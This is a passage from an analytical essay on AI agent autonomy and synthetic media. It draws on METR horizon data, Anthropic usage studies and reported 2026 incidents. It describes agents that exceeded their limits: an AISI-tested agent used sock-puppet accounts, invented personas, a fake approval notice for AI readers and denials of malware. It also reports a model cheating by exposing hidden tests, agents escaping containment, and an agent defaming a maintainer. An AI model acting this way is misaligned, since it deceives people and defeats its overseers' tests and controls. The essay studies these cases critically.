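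METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, explains that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and results vary from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

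In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and published new estimates, among them these:

| Model | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
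| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth, so the last rows are probably somewhat high. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February. The model has a horizon of about 12 hours, still within the range METR considers measurable. Anthropic repeated this figure in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

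The growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. At the slowest rate, horizons become three to four times as long in a year, and at the fastest, about seventeen times as long. The fastest rate is based on the fewest models. Its doubling time also fell from 109 days to 89 when METR changed its tasks, so part of that rate reflects the choice of tasks.

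By then METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. If a model passes nearly every task, the test can't show where its limit is. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

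Cheating made the measurements harder still. In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it had tested before release. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that exposed a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. These actions were unsanctioned, and they also made Sol's measured horizon depend heavily on which runs METR detected as cheating and how it scored them. METR thinks the prompts in its own test software may also affect the cheating rate.

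*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

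This unevenness fits the way developers train models. A program can check whether code passes a test or a sum is correct, so these tasks provide plenty of feedback for reinforcement learning. It is much harder to score the choice of a research question, which may take a year to answer.

Ordinary work also contains ambiguities that METR's tasks mostly leave out. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in METR's original paper, no model exceeded a 30 percent success rate on the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but newer evidence from inside companies also suggests that agents often fail at ordinary work. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's researchers' tasks without help. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four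 hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers may also have given the agents different work as they improved, which would have changed the mix of tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes in Google's internal work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for vague requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

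Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they took its human testers, who were skilled but new to each problem, like freelance contractors. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. His chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of four hours. Dividing that by ten gives 24 minutes, not far from the 16 he derives for OpenAI. The gaps are much larger when he compares company data with extrapolations to newer models. His evidence is good reason to distrust a forecast of month-long autonomous projects, but weaker reason to dismiss METR's measurements of the models it tested.

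The dispute about the longest tasks matters less for synthetic media than it might seem. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Much of the work on the fake news page is also made up of short, separate jobs, such as finding a notice, writing a story, making a picture or answering a comment. Each might take a person an hour or less. METR has not measured horizons for propaganda, but an operator who needs small jobs repeated every day doesn't need a model that can work on a single problem for a week.

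### What people let agents do

Anthropic's February study shows how much of this ability people use. It draws on the company's records of Claude Code, which follow whole sessions but cover only that product, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (agents' individual requests for action) from customers who build on Claude through its programming interface (API). The API sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link the tool calls into complete runs.

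In Claude Code, a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The longest turns changed more. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, duration grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so users' growing trust and ambition probably explain part of it. Duration then fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more routine projects.

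Anthropic infers that the models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and its own staff's records support this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The 45-minute figure is not directly comparable with METR's five-hour horizon, because the first is how long an agent ran and the second is how long a person would have needed to do the task.

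Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that a beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder projects that need more correction.

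Across the API sample, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for highly complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, is close to the routine work of a synthetic media operation, because people who read a false story may still remember it after the operator deletes it.

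These figures come from one company's customers, and Claude produced the labels. In the researchers' manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody involved but sometimes found a person where there was none, so the true share with a person in the loop is probably below 73 percent. That figure could also be too low, because a customer might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests rather than real operations. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls and almost all of the Claude Code data.

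That last limit matters here because software is unusually easy to supervise. A user can run the code and see whether it works before releasing it. The operator of a news page has no comparable way to check whether a story is true, and a dishonest operator would not want one. Human review catches an agent's departures from the reviewer's wishes, so it would not stop false posts on the fake news page, where the person approving them wants to frighten the town.

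### Planning, execution and the choice of goal

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The study separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

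On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Claude took around ten actions per prompt, and sometimes over a hundred. The average rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice's led to five actions and about 600 words. Agents seem able to work alone for longer when users know exactly what they want.

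Claude made 30 percent of the planning decisions, but that does not mean it set 30 percent of the goals. If the fake news page were in the sample, the agent's choice of the day's story would probably count as planning, even though the story would still serve the operator's order.

Research inside AI companies shows the same division at a larger scale. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

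Two months later, METR, an outside organisation, examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that people remained in control, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This account is compatible with the 26 percent, since Claude can lead a piece of work inside a programme that people direct. Outsiders can't check the account closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

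*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI asked its specialists where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from, and that they still credited people with most of them. Researchers in safety and later-stage training credited people with all the main ideas. Those who worked on the initial training said they had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that it had suggested important ideas. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Even when an agent suggests an important idea for a better model, it is helping to carry out a project that its operator chose.

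Turn lengths, approval rates and time horizons all measure execution autonomy, or the ability to use it. They would barely change if the agent chose the goal instead of a person. A self-directed agent could fall within the 73 percent if its owner approved every step without reading it. The study of 400,000 sessions comes closest to addressing who chooses the goal, but it covers only interactive use, in which a person and Claude take turns and the person writes the prompts. It excludes agents that run without such exchanges, which its researchers describe as a substantial share of activity.

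## When agents act beyond their instructions

Records of interactive coding sessions reveal little about agents that run unattended, which provide the best evidence against premise (1). In two cases from 2026, an agent wrote deceptive or defamatory text that, as far as anyone knows, no person had requested.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. An agent on a range receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it over many steps without help. AISI did 122 runs in total, using seven models. To measure the most the agents could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous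 cyber work.

In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long sequence by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't 19 separate incidents.

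That agent began by searching the internet for words related to its challenge. It found an open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to) and apparently mistook it for part of the test. It then tried to get malicious code into the project. On GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code, a project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so the agent researched them and started a small campaign to win their approval.

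Willison (2026) reproduces the sequence from AISI's technical report. The agent proposed the change from one GitHub account and endorsed it from a second, posing as a different person. It emailed both maintainers under invented names. It also left a fake automated notice for later AI agents, stating that the change already had approval. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then used the second account to claim that it had read the code and found nothing wrong, and the first to thank the second for its "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning shows it planning to post the endorsement a few minutes after its rebuttal so that the two wouldn't look coordinated.

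All of this was text, but it was still synthetic media. The fake reviewer was like the second picture that the news-page agent sent to the woman who drove past the power station. In both cases, someone doubted a false claim and the agent responded with more false evidence.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A maintainer refused the change. A suspicious user tested the code, but in an isolated environment made for the purpose, which the agent could briefly access. The people it targeted still had to deal with colleagues and reviewers who didn't exist. AISI thinks the agent nearly succeeded in several cases, because stopping it depended on somebody being alert.

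AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor told it not to, since it had not been clear with earlier models that a prohibition was necessary. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. A nearly impossible task may well push a model towards forbidden routes, but AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

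It is also unclear whether the agent recognised that the maintainers were real, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning refused at one point to continue, saying it would not assist with plans involving social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or approval). AISI took this as evidence that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal doesn't settle whether the agent believed the maintainers were real, because a plan to deceive characters in an exercise would read much the same.

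Some agents in separate runs also began to cooperate without anyone arranging it. One left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The Record describes one agent writing rules for the rest, including a request to share any solutions.

The four questions have fairly clear answers here. AISI chose the goal and started the runs, and the agent chose the means. AISI stopped the agent within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

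### Other incidents in testing

Several related incidents came to light the same summer. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents had shared findings and assignments on an improvised message board for weeks and re-created it after OpenAI deleted it. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

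Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of outside organisations. Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents that involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. AISI's case matters most for synthetic media because its agent relied mainly on deceiving people, which the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents did not involve.

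### The article about Scott Shambaugh

The best-documented case outside a test began in February 2026, when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The proposal responded to a request labelled "Good first issue", which Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, had written to give beginners something to learn on. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and the account evidently belonged to an AI agent, so Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as Willison recounted that week.

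The roughly 1,100-word post attacked Shambaugh by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he calls it an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software for agents that work on a schedule and keep a plain-English file describing their personality. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he had told the agent to set up timed jobs that would check for mentions on GitHub, find projects, write code and propose changes. After that, he says, he gave it very little guidance, mostly in short messages such as "Respond how you want." He says he did not initiate the article or read it before the agent published it. An operator who had ordered the attack would have an obvious reason to deny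 it, but Shambaugh believes him on this point.

The operator also published the personality file. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions and not to let people or AI intimidate it. Its "only real rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file contains none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with these instructions would write a rant about someone who had rejected its code.

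The file also invites the agent to rewrite it. OpenClaw's default version tells an agent that it isn't a chatbot and is "becoming someone". Rathbun's version replaces "becoming someone" with "important". The operator probably made that change, but the agent could have. If the agent wrote some of the more combative lines, part of its standing instructions had no human author, and it is harder to determine who chose its goal than it was for the fake news page.

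Shambaugh also collected the agent's GitHub activity. The agent worked continuously for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the routine work, since a person would have had to sleep, but it doesn't rule out a message from the operator shortly before the article was published.

Shambaugh, whom the article targeted and harmed, reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked straight to its blog. His count is informal, but it suggests that the text persuaded some readers who saw nothing else. The operator could have switched the agent off at any time, but he left it running for six days after the article appeared. He says that when the agent told him about the negative feedback, he replied that it should act more professionally.

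The affair produced a second piece of false text. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had generated them. Shambaugh guesses that the journalists asked a chatbot for quotes or for a whole article, and that it invented some quotes when it couldn't open his blog. If he is right, the false quotations came from careless use of an ordinary chatbot, and nobody wanted them.

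### How much of Moltbook people steered

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only, at first seemed far stronger evidence of agents with their own goals. Within days of its opening on 28 January 2026, accounts there were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion based on crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity, and screenshots had spread across social media.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their operators'. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person can tell it to post at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

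CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

The method needs at least five posts per agent, so it could classify only 9,838 of the roughly 56,000 agents in the data. It classified 15.3 percent of these as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li then traced six themes that had attracted attention and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. The religion, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness all started with agents that posted irregularly. The first agent to post anti-human content fell in the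 middle range, but such content dropped from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of posts after a 44-hour shutdown that required operators to reconnect their agents. The agents' use of "my human" echoed a phrase in the platform's instructions. The evidence on the last theme, claims of a secret language, was mixed.

However, irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is directing an agent. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still running near the end of its data. Ninety-nine acted at irregular intervals, but their median gap between actions was under four minutes, and for many it was under one minute, a pace no person could keep up. The study counted comments as well as posts, so it doesn't test Li's measure directly, but it shows that automated accounts can also act in bursts.

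Li's main check on the method is the shutdown, but Li explains its aftermath inconsistently. Li writes that irregular posters returned first because regular agents had to wait for their operators to notice the outage. Elsewhere, Li attributes a burst of regular posting after the restart to agents that needed no reconfiguration and came back before their operators did. The 54.8 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate.

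More direct evidence also points to heavy human involvement. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and 404 Media reported that people could post as any agent. Four accounts, probably under common control, posted about a third of all comments in the first ten days of Li's data, nearly all of them on a single day.

Besides, Li calls an agent "autonomous" if it posts on a timer. That concerns who starts the activity, whereas premise (1) concerns who chose the goal. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), security researchers at 10a Labs point out that people write the files that set out what each Moltbook agent believes, how it writes and which topics it takes up. They call this "delegated agency". By their account, people had steered even the agents that posted alone, and someone was also prompting a large but uncertain share of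 the others.

The forum contained harmful posts even though people had configured its agents. 10a Labs classified 18.28 percent of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, though its "manipulative" category, by far the largest of the three, may include harmless posts. About 1.5 percent were malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal login details. The researchers worry more about people exploiting agents' trust in what they read than about agents developing bad intentions. An agent that obeyed a malicious post would be serving a goal chosen by a person other than its operator.

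| | AISI's worst case | MJ Rathbun | Moltbook agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did people tell the agent? | To solve a cyber challenge | To contribute code, have strong opinions and push back | What to believe, how to write and when to post |
| What did it produce? | Fake people, endorsements, emails and denials | An article attacking Shambaugh | Posts and comments, many of which people prompted or wrote |
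| Who suffered? | The people it tried to deceive, though AISI found no real-world harm | Shambaugh | Potentially, operators whose agents met scams and malicious instructions |
| Who chose the goal? | AISI | The operator, unless the agent rewrote its own file | Mostly the operators |
| Who starts it? | AISI | Timed jobs that the operator requested | A timer or a person |
| Who chooses the means? | The agent | The agent, if the operator's account is true | The agent, or a person posting through it |
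| Who can stop it? | AISI, once it noticed | The operator | The operator or the platform |

### Bad means or lost direction

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees these incidents as examples of an old problem, in which machine-learning systems find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but violate their designers' intent. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She thinks describing this as AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions behind it, and that the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) uses the term "genie behavior", which fits this view because a genie grants a wish in a form the wisher didn't want.

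The evidence on motive supports Mitchell. AISI concluded that its agent took the unsanctioned actions to solve the range. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is similar, since learning how a scorer works is useful to a system trying to do well on the evaluation.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI systems. He emphasises that, in the same incidents, agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He told Scientific American that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this and still can't. Because models from several developers behave this way, he suspects that the problem is hard to fix and not specific to one company's training, though he thinks the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

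Hobbhahn's point can support a stronger claim, that an agent pursuing a harmful subgoal nobody foresaw is no longer under human direction. An instruction normally excludes some conduct without listing it. AISI wanted the challenge solved inside the simulated network, and "solve the challenge" was shorthand for that. On this view, an agent that emails strangers under false names is doing a different task. The reply is that people also overstep their instructions without abandoning the task. A salesman who lies to customers to meet a target has broken his employer's rules, but he is still working towards the target.

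By the definition of self-direction used here, that reply is correct. The fake reviewer served the challenge, so the AISI agent was human-directed, and its conduct was unsanctioned. But this does much less for the argument from human direction than its defenders need. They infer from premise (1) that harmful synthetic media needs a person with a motive. AISI's staff had a motive, which was to find out how dangerous the models were. Nobody had a motive for deceiving the maintainers. Laws and investigators that deter fraudsters and propagandists wouldn't have prevented those emails, because there was no fraudster to deter. (Who should answer for an agent's conduct is a separate legal question.)

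The evidence for this is still thin. AISI observed the behaviour in ten runs of a hacking exercise, with the filters off and some of the prompts faulty, and it can't estimate how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. The Shambaugh case happened in ordinary use, but the claim that nobody requested the attack depends on an anonymous operator's word.

### Evidence that would show a self-directed goal

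The test proposed for the agent that attacked the journalist would work here too. AISI could in principle have told its agent that it had already passed the challenge, and watched whether it kept inventing reviewers. AISI had good reason to shut the runs down instead, because the agent was dealing with real people, but a laboratory could run the test with simulated maintainers.

One instance of an agent continuing beyond its instructions wouldn't show that it has its own goal, because its saved notes may still list an old task. The evidence would be stronger if the agent gave up progress on its assigned goal to pursue another one, or if it returned to that other goal under unrelated instructions and found new routes when someone blocked the old ones. Investigators would also have to check its files, its training and the messages it had read for evidence that a person had supplied the goal.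 OpenAI's agents found a new route when they re-created their message board, but the board held material for the work they were doing, so their persistence doesn't show a separate goal.

The agents' own statements are poor evidence. A later GitHub comment from Rathbun's account stated that the agent had deployed itself and that its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. The manifestos on Moltbook deserve similar caution because language models readily imitate characters.

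No published account of these incidents describes an agent whose goal had become separate from its instructions, either in a test or outside one. AISI reports no clear sign even of similar unsanctioned activity outside testing. The Shambaugh case comes closest, but the known facts fit an agent whose operator wanted it to contribute code and whose personality file contained an instruction not to back down. After the article, Rathbun kept proposing code changes to other projects and writing about them on its blog.

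## How the need for a human limits synthetic media

In AISI's test nobody wanted to deceive the maintainers, so premise (2) needs weakening. Somebody must still want something badly enough to set a system to work. Premise (3) is that this need for a person limits the amount and effect of harmful media. Testing it requires separating the limits that come from the person from those that would exist without one.

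### Limits on operators and on audiences

Three limits come with a human operator:

- Someone must want the harm, or want something that the harm would help to bring about.
- Someone must spend time on it.
- Someone must accept the risk of being caught.

Three more would hold whoever or whatever directed the system:

- The content has to reach people.
- They have to believe it, or at least respond to it.
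- It has to change what they do.

Defenders of premise (3) often cite evidence about audiences, such as findings that fakes rarely sway elections. That evidence can show that the threat is small, but not that human direction is the reason. If the picture of the burning power station fails because nobody in the town looks at it, it would also have failed if a machine had decided to make it.

A telephone hoax from the 2024 US primaries shows the operator's limits. That January, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the magician said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, and the consultant faced a $6 million fine. The fact-checkers thought the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.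 Other campaigns may have feared a similar fine, or they may have seen nothing worth copying.

People with a reputation to protect seem to respond to this kind of risk. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious or promotional to reduce their legal and reputational risks. Someone who works for a foreign government is harder to find and has less to fear. The US Justice Department has pursued foreign bot operations under economic emergency and money laundering laws, but The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes this enforcement as reactive and case by case, and says that it leaves the underlying infrastructure largely alone.

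### A worked example

A simple formula combines the limits:

harm = people with a motive × items each can make × audience per item × effect per viewer

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people want towns across the country to distrust their power stations. Each can spare ten hours a week, and a false story with a doctored photograph takes an hour to make, so each makes ten a week. Each story gets 500 views, and one viewer in 1,000 ignores the next genuine safety notice because of it. Each week's stories therefore lead 100 × 10 × 500 × 0.001 = 500 people to ignore a safety notice.

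A generator cuts the time per item to six minutes, so each person makes 100 items. If each item still got 500 views, the number of people harmed would rise to 5,000. But readers have limited time for stories about power stations. If total views stay at 500,000 a week, each item gets 50 views, and the number of people harmed stays at 500.

An agent saves most of the operator's time. Suppose it makes 1,000 items a week for each operator. If total views stayed fixed, each item would get five views, and the extra output would achieve nothing. However, an agent can also open accounts, tag journalists and answer comments, which may bring in readers who would never have seen a picture posted once, and it can argue with them individually. If this raises the average to 50 views per item and the share of viewers affected to two in 1,000, the harm reaches 10,000 people.

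| Invented case | Sources of campaigns | Items per source each week | Views per item | Viewers affected | People harmed each week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work by hand | 100 people | 10 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| Generator, no shortage of attention | 100 people | 100 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Generator, fixed attention | 100 people | 100 | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| Agents | 100 people | 1,000 | 50 | 2 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
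| Agents plus self-directed systems | 100 people and 100 systems | 1,000 | 50 | 2 in 1,000 | 20,000 |

Only the last row requires an AI that chooses its own goals. Such an AI can run campaigns that no person wanted, which neither a generator nor a human-directed agent can do. The other factors can all increase while a person chooses every goal.

Premise (3) relies on the first factor being small, but the example shows why that may not be enough. Each motivated person harms five people a week working by hand and 100 with an agent, so 100 motivated people with agents do as much damage as 2,000 working by hand.

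The first factor can also grow, because the count has to include people like the owner who told an agent only to "grow this account". The factors affect one another and nobody has measured most of them, so the formula has no predictive value, but it helps show which limit a piece of evidence is about.

### Evidence that the effects have been small

Before the 2024 elections, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared such fears with what happened. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to make political content in that year's elections worldwide. They judged whether each maker had meant to deceive and, for the deceptive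 cases, estimated the cost of making something similar without AI.

In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Candidates and their supporters mostly used AI to improve their campaign materials, and one Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read out what he typed. The content in the 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor for a few hundred dollars at most. Often even that was unnecessary. Someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" out of a real speech. In the US election, the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content.

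The database can't include fakes that nobody noticed, and it may have missed others. A German Marshall Fund list that started a few months earlier has 133 entries. The cost comparison also considers only one item at a time. If a hired editor charged $300 a picture, matching a single fake photograph would be affordable, but supplying the fake news page with a picture every day would cost about $110,000 a year. The review is good evidence that AI made little difference to one-off political fakes in 2024, but weaker evidence about campaigns that depend on producing many fakes.

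Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the small effect to demand. People look for information that fits their worldview, so a successful false story mostly reaches those who already agree with it and don't need a polished fake to be convinced. Additional stories compete for the same readers' attention.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued much the same in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), before those elections. They considered fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. On quantity, they pointed out that misinformation is already abundant and free, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it, and a small, very active group consumes most. A greater supply would increase the spread of misinformation only if people wanted it and couldn't find it. The fixed-attention row in the table is based on this reasoning.

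Better fakes face a similar obstacle, because most people get their news from a handful of popular outlets and would never see the improvement. AI can also make reliable news more appealing. Since reliable news is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much to outweigh that gain. The main limit on personalised messages is the cost of reaching people, and political advertising has small effects whether or not a campaign targets it. Simon and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, so the argument may not apply in a country with few trusted outlets.

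One older argument for scepticism, that fakes are difficult and expensive to make, is now out of date. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), a commentary by the analyst Peter Carlyon, noted that one popular fake video of the actor Tom Cruise took months of training, expensive graphics processors and a skilled impersonator. Less than a year later, CSIS put the price of 30 minutes of customised audio in a target's voice at under $10, and video generators now produce clips from a written description.

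Carlyon's other main point, that many people share fakes they know to be fake, has held up better. Millions viewed an image of football fans in Madrid waving a giant Palestinian flag, although it looked like a video game, because they found its meaning heartening. The need for people to believe a fake therefore limits its influence less than it first appears. A crude picture of the power station on fire could still help people who already distrust the operators feel that others share their distrust.

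By 2026 the output of influence campaigns had clearly grown, but their effect on opinion remained uncertain. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence the public. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Follower counts don't measure persuasion, because followers may ignore what an account posts. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts of one agent-run Iranian campaign, according to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, but it is not known how many of them changed their minds.

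A case from the US midterms suggests that the audience limits may be loosening in one respect. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. Simon, Altay and Mercier were reassured that people rely on a few mainstream sources. If AI assistants become one of those sources and repeat what they find, a false story can reach people who would never have visited the page that published it.

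### Whether people can spot a fake

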